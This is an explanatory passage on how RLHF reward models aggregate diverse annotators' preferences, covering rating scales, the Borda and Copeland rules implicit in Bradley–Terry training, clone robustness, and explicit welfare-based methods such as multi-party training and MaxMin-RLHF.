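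In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports that annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator used the extreme scores of 1 and 5 10% of the time, while another used them 81% of the time. The annotators' rankings agreed more closely when they compared pairs than when they gave scores.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, tries to correct for such habits. The method fits a line for each person,

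rating = slope × model's reward + offset,

and then pulls the line towards the average person's, more strongly if the person has given few ratings. Raj tested it on PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations that participants from 75 countries scored from 0 to 100. For 1,394 people, the typical error in predicting ratings the method had not seen fell from 25.5 points to 23.3, a reduction of 8.58%. On PluriHarms, a collection of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the reduction was 9.66%.

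The method needs about five ratings from each person before it beats a single line for everyone, and it made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. Demographic information was a poor substitute for those ratings, because only gender, out of six characteristics, was reliably linked to people's offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

Most of the improvement on PRISM came from correcting the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%. Correcting the slopes as well added only about one percentage point. But only the slopes affect which response the sum rule chooses, since an offset adds the same amount to all of a person's ratings. A person may have a steep slope because their preferences are strong or because they like to use the whole scale, and Raj's method predicts their ratings equally well in either case. The method barely changes the order of any one person's scores,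 so its accuracy at predicting which of two responses a person prefers stayed at 68.3%.

### Anchors

Another approach compares responses with fixed thresholds as well as with each other. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that gives each response an average reward and a spread, which represents uncertainty and disagreement. Comparisons between responses alone can't determine the averages and spreads, because multiplying all of them by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

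Two thresholds solve this problem. Suppose we put them at 0 and 1, and a response passes the lower one 84% of the time and the upper one 50% of the time. Its average is 1, because it passes the upper threshold half the time. Its standard deviation is also 1, because it falls below the lower threshold 16% of the time, which is about how often a normally distributed quantity falls more than one standard deviation below its average. If the response passed the lower threshold 98% of the time instead, the average would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be about a half.

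Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets in which annotators disagreed. Among models trained on the MultiPref dataset, accuracy on the RewardBench test was 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model, 73.2% for the model with averages and spreads, and between 78.4% and 82.1% for models with anchors. The gains were less consistent on a second test, PPE-P, where the Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3% and one of the anchored models scored 58.2%.

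The thresholds came from another reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from the annotators, so some of the improvement may reflect information from those models about good answers. The method also fits one scale for everyone, so it doesn't compare one annotator's unit with another's. That comparison would require each annotator to judge responses against the same two thresholds. We would still have to assume that the distance between the thresholds matters equally to everyone, which is a version of the equal-range method.

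Halpern and colleagues note that an annotator's response time can also carry information about how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* uses additional signals of strength to learn more from limited data, but it still identifies utilities only up to a constant. Comparing response times between people would not settle whose preference is stronger either, since some people answer every question quickly.

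### When the same person gives different answers

All these methods assume that annotators have stable preferences to measure. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested this in PRISM and PluriHarms by comparing pairs of ratings that the same person gave to identical or very similar items. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100, as they did in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

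One PRISM participant scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms participant rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, and a reworded version of much the same request at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt and the reply were both repeated exactly. They judged that in 25 cases the person probably had no real preference, and that in 14 the person had formed one on the spot. These classifications involve judgement, and the PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts.

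A reward model could treat such variation as noise around a true preference. Ghafouri and colleagues object that the inconsistency is not random. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

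Ghafouri and colleagues studied ratings, not comparisons, and they leave open whether removing these annotators would improve a reward model. But if strict annotators are also more consistent than lenient ones when making comparisons, their learned rewards would have larger gaps, so adding separately learned rewards would favour them.

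## What rule does ordinary preference training already apply?

Developers who fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons have already adopted an aggregation rule. Under ideal conditions it is the Borda count, which ranks a response by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. This rule largely ignores how strongly people prefer a response, so it can pick a different one from the sum rule. The result also depends on which alternatives are in the data. (Utility in this section means strength of preference.)

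### Why the fit follows Borda scores

Suppose 65% of people rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other 35% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always chooses the response they prefer, and we compare each pair equally often.

| Response | Rank for the 65% | Rank for the 35% | Average win rate (Borda score) | Fitted Bradley–Terry score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 65% | 1.51 | 2 |
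| B | 2nd | 1st | 67.5% | 1.59 | 1 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 17.5% | 0 | 0 |

A beats B and C 65% of the time each. B beats A only 35% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is higher, at 67.5%. The fitted reward model therefore scores B highest, although 65% of people like A best.

The proof takes two steps. Let P(y over z) be the share of people who prefer y to z, and suppose we draw both responses in each comparison from the same pool. If we change the score of y slightly and keep the other scores fixed, the average Bradley–Terry loss changes in proportion to

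average over z of [predicted chance that y beats z − P(y over z)].

This must be zero at the minimum, so each response's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, which is its Borda score. In the example, the fitted scores predict that A beats B 48% of the time and C 82% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, but their average, 65%, matches A's actual average win rate.

For the second step, consider a response with score t. Its average predicted win rate is

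f(t) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − r(z)))).

Every response faces the same pool, so the function f is the same for all of them, and it rises with t. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score. (The pool includes y itself, and we count a comparison of y with itself as half a win.)

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the first step back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who worked on ranking players in tournaments. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) stated the result for RLHF. The result assumes that the developers know the exact share of people who prefer each response in every pair, that each response can have any score regardless of the others' scores, and that the best scores are finite. If one response wins every comparison, its score grows without limit, so theorists add a small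 penalty for large scores. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the ranking still follows average win rates with that penalty.

Real training data contain few comparisons per prompt, and a single neural network scores every response, so the reward model only approximates Borda. Reinforcement learning can then magnify small differences in score. In the example, B's score is only 0.08 higher than A's, but with a penalty weight β of 0.05, training raises the odds of B over A almost fivefold.

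### Many weak preferences against a few strong ones

Suppose 60 people each gain 1 from response X and 40 people each gain 3 from response Y. The sum rule picks Y, by 120 to 60. But if everyone always chooses the response they prefer, X wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. We would see the same data if the 40 people gained 300 each.

Annotators' errors give some information about how strong their preferences are. If the Bradley–Terry model describes each person's choices, with these gains as the score differences, the 60 people choose X 73% of the time and the 40 choose Y 95% of the time. X then wins 46% of all comparisons, and the pooled fit favours Y. If everyone became twice as consistent, so that the score differences doubled, X would win 53% and the fit would favour X again. So more careful annotators can move the result further from the sum rule.

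Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for poorer students. Because most of the feedback comes from these users, training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

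Pooled training, like any Borda count, uses only the positions of responses in each person's ranking. A step from second to first place therefore counts the same whether the person hardly cares or cares a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, since a system that caters to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

They also show that the fit ranks responses by average utility if people's utilities vary around the average in the same random way for every response, for example with the same bell-shaped spread. Without this condition, the fit can produce a different ranking even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair. In the example with A, B and C, suppose the larger group's utilities are 3, 1 and 0 and the smaller group's are 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 1.95, 1.35 and 0.35, in the same order as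 the majority's preferences, but the fit puts B first.

Pooling comparisons can combine different standards as well as different people. In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, the model trained only on helpfulness did so in 52.4%, and the model trained on both did so in 25.1%. Training on the pooled data determined how much helpfulness would outweigh a given amount of harm, although nobody had chosen that tradeoff.

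### Majority votes and Copeland's rule

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the rule. In the proof above, P(y over z) becomes 1 if the majority prefers y and 0 if it prefers z, so a response's average win rate becomes the share of majority contests that it wins. Ranking options by this number is Copeland's rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that a reward model fitted to majority labels follows it. (If the majority's choices form a consistent ranking, the scores again need a penalty to keep them finite.)

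In the example, A beats both B and C by a majority, so A now comes first. Copeland's rule always picks a response that beats every other one by a majority, whereas the Borda count might not. But Copeland's rule treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority, so it discards even more information about the minority than ordinary pooling does.

Xiao and colleagues use this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice. Developers often collect only one label per pair, so each recorded share is 0 or 1 and the ordinary fit follows Copeland's rule on the recorded labels. But a single label may not match the majority's view. Suppose a different randomly chosen person labels each of the three pairs in the example. A wins both of its comparisons only 42% of the time, and B wins both of its own 35% of the time. In the remaining 23% of cases, the labels form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and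 C over A, and all three responses tie. A reward model also learns from many similar pairs, and averaging over their labels would roughly recover the original shares, so the fit would again follow the Borda count.

### Near-duplicate responses

Suppose the language model generates a second version of A that differs by only a few words, and people choose between the two versions at random. Each version of A now beats B and C 65% of the time and the other version 50% of the time, for an average of 60%. B loses to both versions 65% of the time, so its average falls from 67.5% to 57%. Both versions of A rank above B, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

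This can easily happen in practice because a language model often gives the same answer in many wordings. The number of wordings in the data depends on how developers sample and filter responses, and is weak evidence of what people want.

Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of a response barely changes the other scores and gives the copy nearly the same score as the original. They prove that the standard fit isn't robust in this sense. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and simulate three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Romance-focused descriptions had the highest average reward until the researchers added near-duplicates, after which art-focused descriptions did. The researchers built this example to illustrate the problem, and it doesn't show how often the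 problem occurs in real data.

As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight based on how unusual it is. They represent responses as points in a space and weight each one by the share of the space closer to it than to any other response in the data, so near-copies split one region between them. If the two versions of A share the weight that A had alone, B comes first again.

The method is robust to near-copies, but someone has to decide which responses count as close. The software that places responses in the space may put two medical answers almost at the same point when they differ by a single digit in the dose. The guarantee assumes that people value nearby responses about equally, which would be badly wrong here.

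Because other alternatives affect the result, annotators can also change the winner by lying about them. If the 65% who like A best falsely rank C above B, B's average win rate falls to 35% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda is well known to be vulnerable to this kind of lie.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers response A to response B, the Borda count never ranks A below B, but an actual reward model can, because it can't score each response separately. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) discovered this failure in linear reward models, which multiply each of a response's features by a fixed weight and add the results. Training only the last layer of an existing network produces such a model.

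The following example adapts theirs. Four responses differ in length and clarity, both measured relative to response F. Seventy percent of the annotators like length but value clarity ten times as much, and the other 30% care only about brevity. Every annotator always chooses the response they prefer.

| Response | Length | Clarity | Utility for the 70% | Utility for the 30% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
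| D | 2 | 1 | 12 | −2 | 1.00 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 11 | −1 | 0.71 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| G | −0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Everyone prefers G to F, the larger group because G is clearer and the smaller group because G is shorter. But if we compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of 0.29 and clarity a weight of 0.42, so G scores lower than F.

The two groups disagree about the other five pairs, and 70% choose the longer response in each pair. These pairs largely determine the weights. The model would rank G above F only if its weight for clarity were more than five times its weight for length. That would make its predictions for the disputed pairs worse, and it would improve its prediction for F and G only slightly because their features are so similar.

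Ge and colleagues prove that linear reward models trained with any of the usual loss functions can reverse a unanimous preference. Replacing individual labels with majority votes doesn't help, because in the linear setting every rule that uses only the majority's choices can do the same.

More flexible reward models have the same weakness. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to simple neural networks with one hidden layer and limited weights. They construct a different set of responses for each size of model. So no fixed size rules out the failure, but the theorem doesn't show that today's much larger reward models often fail on real data.

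Changing the data works better, at least in theory. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the weights as a limited budget. When people disagree, large weights produce overconfident predictions, so the model can't satisfy every comparison by making its weights larger. Common comparisons, and those between very different responses, have the most influence on how the model uses this budget. If the differences between compared responses all have the same size and point equally often in every direction of the feature space, a linear reward model respects unanimous preferences under some further assumptions, though it can still contradict the majority's ranking. Such data would be hard to collect, because developers compare responses that a language model happens to write.

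Another approach, from *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026), keeps the data unchanged and adds a separate correction to each response's linear score. It looks for the smallest corrections that make the scores respect unanimous preferences and, as far as possible, majority preferences. These corrections don't carry over to new responses, so a second version also penalises the errors that the linear score makes without them. On a dataset of real preferences, the uncorrected linear score from this second version violated unanimous or majority preferences 16.12% less often than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model.

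Hollender and Kraiczy argue that this failure matters even though large groups of annotators rarely agree completely, because the "voters" can also be principles. If a developer collects separate comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, a reward model trained on them could prefer a response that is worse on all three.

### How far does training depart from the sum rule?

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) shows conditions under which pooled training gives each person the same average utility as a system that picks an annotator at random for every question and copies that person's choice. The result applies to a model that chooses between two options with the probabilities that its fitted scores predict. It assumes that utilities are linear in known features and that the model faces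 the same kinds of choice in use as in training.

Training matches the model's average predictions to people's average choices, so a model that acts on those predictions does as well for everyone, on average, as a randomly chosen annotator would. This follows from much the same equation as the Borda result. If annotators make no errors and contribute equally, the system becomes a random dictatorship, in which each annotator has the same chance of deciding.

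Wojtowicz and colleagues compared a random dictatorship with the sum rule on four datasets of human choices. They measured how much total utility each method gains over tossing a coin between the two options. The majority margin in the table is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides, so a margin of 0.60 means an 80% to 20% split.

| Dataset | Average majority margin | Share of the sum rule's gain lost |
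|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot responses (Community Alignment) | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Where to send donated food | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare (Moral Machine) | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people disagree more, but some of it comes from choosing at random, regardless of how strong the preferences are. Suppose 80 people prefer X and 20 prefer Y, all equally strongly. The sum rule always picks X. Copying a random annotator picks X 80% of the time and loses 40% of the possible gain. A chatbot strongly optimized for high scores through reinforcement learning would almost always pick X and lose almost nothing.

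The figures also depend on how Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated utility. They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, so people who choose more consistently count for more in the total, whether or not they care more.

A related result explains why pooled training misses the sum rule's best choice even with unlimited data. Slightly increasing the weight of one person's answers to one question may raise or lower total utility. In a pooled fit these effects average to zero, but many of them need not be zero individually. They would all be zero if the weights already gave the highest total utility that reweighting can achieve, so when some are not, developers could raise the total by reweighting the data. To find better weights, they have to know who gave each answer and how to compare people's utilities.

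Even the sum rule would leave some of the 2,387 annotators in the Community Alignment data worse off than they would be with a coin toss. Pooled training and the random dictatorship would also leave some annotators worse off.

### Compromise or blandness?

One defence of the Borda count, set out by Halpern and colleagues, is that it favours responses many people find acceptable over responses that divide them. In the example with A, B and C, nobody ranks B last, but 35% of people rank A last. When millions of people share one chatbot, it seems reasonable to avoid answers that a third of them like least.

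Critics of Borda reply that it favours bland answers. A joke that most people love and some people hate may lose to one that makes nobody laugh. Rankings also can't show how acceptable a compromise is. The 65% who put B second may like it almost as much as A or find it nearly as bad as C, but B's Borda score is the same in both cases.

Another weakness of the defence is that B wins only if C is in the pool. If developers compare just A and B, the Borda count becomes a simple majority vote and picks A, the more divisive response. The other responses the language model generates therefore partly determine how much pooled training favours compromise.

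## How can a system be trained on a chosen rule?

Developers can train a model on a rule of their choice if they record who made each comparison, learn a separate reward for each person or group, and then combine the rewards explicitly. They can sometimes apply the sum rule without those records. Either way, they have to put people's rewards on a common scale by assumption, because comparisons don't supply one. (Utility in this section means strength of preference, and a reward is an estimate of it.)

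### Multi-party training

Zhong and colleagues designed a method for training one model on the preferences of several parties. A party is any lasting source of preferences, such as one person or a group represented by several annotators. Training has four steps:

1. Record the party with every comparison.
2. Learn a reward for each party. A pretrained language model turns each response into a list of numbers, called features, and a party's reward is a weighted sum of them. There may be thousands of features, so Zhong and colleagues assume that every party's weights are a mixture of the same few patterns. Comparisons from all parties help to find the patterns, but each party has its own mixture.
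3. Choose a welfare function. For any policy, the developers calculate each party's average reward over all prompts. They then combine these averages with the sum, product or minimum rule.
4. Optimise cautiously. Every estimated reward has a margin of error. The developers score each policy by its welfare under the least favourable rewards within those margins, and pick the policy with the highest score.

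The last step guards against responses that look good only because few people have judged them. Suppose a well-tested response is worth about 5 to each of two parties, give or take 0.5, and a rarely compared one is worth about 6 to each, give or take 2. The rarely compared response has the higher estimated product, 36 against 25. But its worst-case product is 4 × 4 = 16, compared with 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 for the well-tested response, so the well-tested response is the cautious choice.

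In the third step, the product rule multiplies averages over prompts, so a model trained this way may favour Ann on one prompt and Bob on the next instead of compromising on each. The reason is the same as in the earlier example, where multiplying expected utilities favoured a risky plan that gave 9 to Ann or Bob and 1 to the other over a safe plan worth 4 to each.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one that always gives the same response to the same prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in welfare is at most a constant times

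C × √((r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of comparisons from each party, M the number of parties, d the number of features and r the number of shared patterns. C is larger when the data contain little information about the responses that the best policy would give. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit. More parties help too, because the term that contains d is divided by M. The same formula holds for all three rules, so these guarantees give developers no reason to prefer the rule that is easiest to learn.

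For the product rule, they also show that the learned policy is approximately efficient, meaning that no other policy could make one party much better off without making someone worse off. This guarantee weakens as the number of parties grows.

The proof requires each party to supply many more comparisons than there are features, which a large stakeholder group might manage but a single annotator rarely would. So far, Zhong and colleagues have tested the method only in small simulations. In the main one, 24 parties in three clusters with different tastes judged nine possible responses to each of three prompts. Ordinary pooling fell well short of the best policy no matter how much data it used, even when every party had equal weight. The multi-party method did better at every sample size, and its policy also beat the pooled one under the sum and minimum rules. The clusters disagreed by design,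 so the simulation doesn't show how large the benefit would be with real annotators.

Somebody also has to decide who the parties are. Zhong and colleagues give every party equal weight, so under the sum or product rule a group gains influence if the developers split it into two parties.

### The constant that sets the zero

The product rule needs positive utilities, and Bradley–Terry rewards have no meaningful zero. Zhong and colleagues solve this by adding the same constant to every party's rewards, large enough to make them all positive. The constant doesn't affect any predicted choice, so comparison data can't be used to check whether it is right. They acknowledge that a different constant may lead to a different policy. They get a common unit for the rewards by assuming that the same Bradley–Terry curve, with the same amount of noise, describes every party's choices.

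They favour the product rule partly because one party's choice of unit doesn't affect the rule's result. A shared constant removes that advantage. Suppose three parties' learned rewards are −1, 1 and 1 for response X, and 0.2 each for response Y.

| Constant added | First party's learned rewards | Product for X | Product for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Unchanged | 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 | 3.2 × 3.2 × 3.2 = 32.8 | Y |
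| 10 | Unchanged | 9 × 11 × 11 = 1,089 | 10.2 × 10.2 × 10.2 = 1,061 | X |
| 3 | Halved | 2.5 × 4 × 4 = 40 | 3.1 × 3.2 × 3.2 = 31.7 | X |

The second row shows the effect of a zero point far from the actual rewards. The constant must be larger than any reward the model allows, so if actual rewards are much smaller, the product rule will mostly agree with the sum rule, which picks X here.

In the last row, the first party has the same preferences but chooses less consistently, which halves its learned rewards. Its dislike of X then looks milder, and X wins. This is because the noise halves the rewards but not the constant, so the party's total is not halved.

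Zhong and colleagues mention that developers could avoid this by measuring each party's gains from its own reference point, as Nash did. The developers would then have to justify their choice of reference point, such as the starting model's average reward.

### Dishonest annotators and hidden groups

Multi-party training assumes that people answer honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) later found that honesty isn't always a party's best strategy under such procedures, including the cautious one described here.

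In *Principled RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) address both ordinary aggregation and dishonesty. For ordinary comparisons, they estimate each individual's reward and combine the rewards using a rule from a family that includes the sum rule and leximin. They assume that the same curve links everyone's rewards to their choices and that all rewards lie between the same two limits. The limits prevent an annotator who always picks the same response from having infinite influence. But limits alone don't determine where each person's zero lies, and applying leximin requires knowing who is worst off.

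To deal with dishonesty, Park and colleagues ask annotators to state probabilities, such as 70% for one response and 30% for another, which the developers combine directly without estimating rewards. A mechanism inspired by auction theory makes truthful reports the best strategy, and the resulting rule still maximises a measure of welfare.

The classic mechanism in auction theory charges each person for the loss their report causes to others. Suppose having X instead of Y is worth $3 to Ann, and having Y instead of X is worth $2 to Bob. If both are honest, X wins and Ann pays $2, which is what Bob loses because of her. If Bob claims Y is worth $4 to him, Y wins, but he pays $3 for something worth $2 to him, so he no longer benefits from exaggerating. However, this mechanism measures preferences in money, so a rich annotator can outbid a poor one who cares more.

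Chakraborty and colleagues introduced MaxMin-RLHF in 2024 for cases where nobody has labelled the groups. The method starts by guessing which annotators belong together and fits a Bradley–Terry model to each group. It then moves each annotator to the group whose model best explains their choices, refits the models, and repeats. Once the groups are stable, training maximises the reward of the worst-off group.

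The arbitrary zeros of learned rewards are a serious problem for the minimum rule because it compares levels. Unless developers justify a zero for each group, the group with the lowest rewards may not be the worst off.

The rule also does not depend on group size. This protects small minorities, but a handful of unusual annotators can control the result if the clustering puts them in their own group.

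### The sum rule without names

Pooled comparisons can't generally reveal average utility, but they can if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. This means that for everyone who departs from the average in one direction, someone else departs equally far in the opposite direction. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias make this assumption in *The Sign Estimator*.

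Under this assumption, most choices favour the response with the higher average utility. If two responses have the same average, then for everyone who leans towards one, someone else leans equally far towards the other, so the choices split evenly. Raising one response's average then pushes its share of the choices above 50%.

The sign estimator therefore needs to learn only which response people choose more often. For each comparison its loss is

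−1 if the chosen response has the higher score, and +1 if it has the lower score.

Minimising the average makes the scores agree with as many choices as possible. The usual Bradley–Terry loss also depends on the size of the score gap, so a few lopsided comparisons can change the ranking it produces. In the earlier example where 65% of people rank A first but the pooled fit puts B first, the sign estimator puts A first. With that example's utilities, A also has the highest average utility.

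The new loss removes a bias against people with steady preferences. Aouad and colleagues show that, when the feature differences between compared responses follow a bell-shaped distribution, the ordinary fit is a weighted average of people's preferences. Each person's weight is proportional to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that they pick a given response. This product is 0.25 for an even choice and 0.0475 for a choice they make 95% of the time, so someone whose choices almost never vary has almost no weight.

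The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people, each a language model's imitation of a real American who had answered about 500 interview questions. For 43,834 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset, GPT-4o mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer to the other. The researchers then fitted a reward with 2,880 features to each simulated person and treated the average of these rewards as the truth.

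With 200,000 training comparisons, the ordinary fit's weights pointed 63° away from the true average, where 0° would be perfect and 90° would mean no relation. Although these simulated preferences weren't symmetric, the sign estimator reduced the angle to 41°. It also reduced the share of pairs that the model ranked differently than the true average did, from about 12% to 8%.

It also did better than the clustering step from MaxMin-RLHF, even though only the clustering step used information about who made each comparison. Clustering into two groups did better than ordinary pooling, but accuracy fell with three or five groups, perhaps because each group had too little data.

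These results are encouraging but depend on the simulation. Its true average adds up rewards with the same assumed noise for everyone, so the results aren't evidence that real people's preferences share a unit. The method also needs a lot of data, since the guaranteed limit on its error halves only when the number of comparisons increases eightfold.

Symmetry fails when a minority has much more at stake. Suppose 70% of people prefer X to Y by 1, and the other 30% prefer Y by 10. On average, people prefer Y by 2.3. Aouad and colleagues use a similar example to criticize ordinary training. But if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, X wins about 51% of comparisons, so the sign estimator also picks X.

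### One comparison or two?

The sum rule requires only the average utility, whereas rules that favour equality also depend on how utilities are spread. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one response has a utility of 2 for everyone, and another has a utility of 3 for half the people and 1 for the other half. Both responses have the same total utility. But if we take one person from each half, the product is 2 × 2 = 4 for the first response and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second, so the product rule ranks the first response higher.

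Suppose each annotator compares these two responses once, and half choose each one. We would see the same result if everyone were indifferent and answered at random, in which case the product rule would rank the two responses equally. More annotators wouldn't help us tell these populations apart.

A second answer from each person would help. Indifferent people who compare the same pair twice give the same answer 50% of the time. In the divided population, everyone has a reward gap of 1 between the two responses, so under the Bradley–Terry model they pick their favourite 73% of the time and give the same answer twice in 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%, of cases. Developers can use this extra consistency to tell disagreement from indifference, but only if they know which answers came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without this information, no method that minimises an average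 loss over the data can reliably estimate how much people's reward gaps vary, even with unlimited data.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) extends the idea to questions about different pairs of responses. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's known features, with weights that differ between people. Two answers from each person then show how the weights vary together, such as whether people who like shorter responses also tend to like blunter ones.

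In this model, one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest total utility. This doesn't contradict the general impossibility, because each person's utilities for all responses now depend on the same weights, and comparisons of many different pairs provide information that a single pair can't. Finding the spread requires two comparisons per person, which are also enough to find the whole distribution of weights and therefore to apply any of the rules discussed here.

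Halpern and colleagues describe a similar result for people who choose with Bradley–Terry noise, again under some conditions on the population. They also report that asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal the distribution.

A second comparison shows how utilities are spread on a scale the developers have already fixed, so extra answers still don't provide a common unit.

A single graded comparison, in which people say how much better one response is than the other, can replace the second question. This works only if annotators mean the same thing by "much better", and the evidence that they do is weak.

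Some developers would not need to collect more feedback, since InstructGPT's rankings already contained many comparisons per person and Anthropic's early data were graded.

### An experiment with consensus statements

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment that applied explicit rules to real people's disagreements. Groups of four or five people in the UK wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model then wrote 16 statements that the group might agree on.

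Bakker and colleagues used a reward model to predict how much a person would agree with a statement, given that person's opinion. They used a chosen rule to combine the predictions for each statement, and showed the group the statement that ranked highest. Participants rated their agreement on a seven-point scale. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that utilities were cardinal and comparable between participants.

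Participants rated three statements produced using the sum rule alongside the opinions of the other group members. They preferred their favourite statement to their favourite opinion about 65% of the time.

In a separate test, the researchers ranked the candidates by the sum, product and minimum rules. If the rule mattered, the statements each rule chose should have done best by that rule's own standard, but none reliably did. In the only comparison that clearly differed from chance, the sum rule's statements scored higher for the least satisfied member than the minimum rule's.

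This surprising result may be luck. If the nine comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 95% confidence level would be about 37%. But that still leaves unexplained why the expected differences did not appear. Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements with high average agreement also tend to satisfy dissenters, so the three rules favour similar statements.

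The predictions may also have been too inaccurate for the minimum rule, which relies on the lowest of four or five uncertain numbers. An average is less sensitive because some of the errors cancel out. Another possible reason is that the researchers trained the reward model only to predict which of two statements the same person would prefer. This training doesn't determine whether a score of 1 for Ann means more agreement than a score of 0 for Bob, so the minimum rule may have protected someone other than the person who agreed least.

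The choice of which participants' opinions were given to the model had a clearer effect than the choice of rule. When the model wrote a statement without some participants' opinions, those participants agreed with it an average of 0.47 points less than the others did. Leaving people out of the data may therefore be a bigger problem for developers than which rule they choose.

### Changing the rule during training

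Bakker and colleagues used the rules to choose between finished statements. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, changed the rule during training itself. They combined two qualities, helpfulness and harmlessness, instead of different people's preferences. The ordinary method adds the two rewards. Theirs first changes the harmlessness reward h to

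2h if h is zero or less, and log(h + 1) if h is above zero.

Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for each. Both add up to 2. After the change, the first gets 3 − 2 = 1 and the second gets 1 + 0.69 = 1.69. The logarithm makes further gains count for less, as in the product rule, and the factor of 2 penalizes harm more heavily.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, that differed only in this step. A larger model judged their answers. Excluding ties, the version with the new rule won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness.

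The extra penalty seems to have mattered more than the logarithm. Removing the logarithm barely changed the results, while removing the penalty made the model much less helpful because it often avoided the question. The researchers tuned the new rule's settings on validation data but compared it with a plain, equally weighted sum. A sum with more weight on harmlessness might have done as well, so the experiment is only modest evidence against using a sum.

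### How the methods set their scales

| Method | Rules | Preferences kept separate | What puts rewards on one scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Sum, product, minimum | Labelled parties | Equal noise and one added constant |
| Park and colleagues | Sum, leximin and others | Individuals | The same choice curve and limits for everyone |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Minimum | Groups inferred from choices | Equal noise in every group |
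| *The Sign Estimator* | Sum | None | Equal noise for everyone |
| Bakker and colleagues | Sum, product, minimum | Individuals, through their written opinions | One network that scores everyone |

Most of these methods treat equally consistent choices as equally strong preferences. Bakker and colleagues' network instead gives two people the same scores if they write the same opinion, even if one cares far more than the other. It may also give larger scores to people who write forcefully, which would favour confident writers.

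In one test, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) treats people's rescaled ratings of four coffees as their utilities. The researchers turn the ratings into one comparison per person for training and hide the ratings themselves from the learning method. They can then use the ratings to measure how much utility a policy gives people. They mainly compare policies that differ by group with a single policy for everyone.

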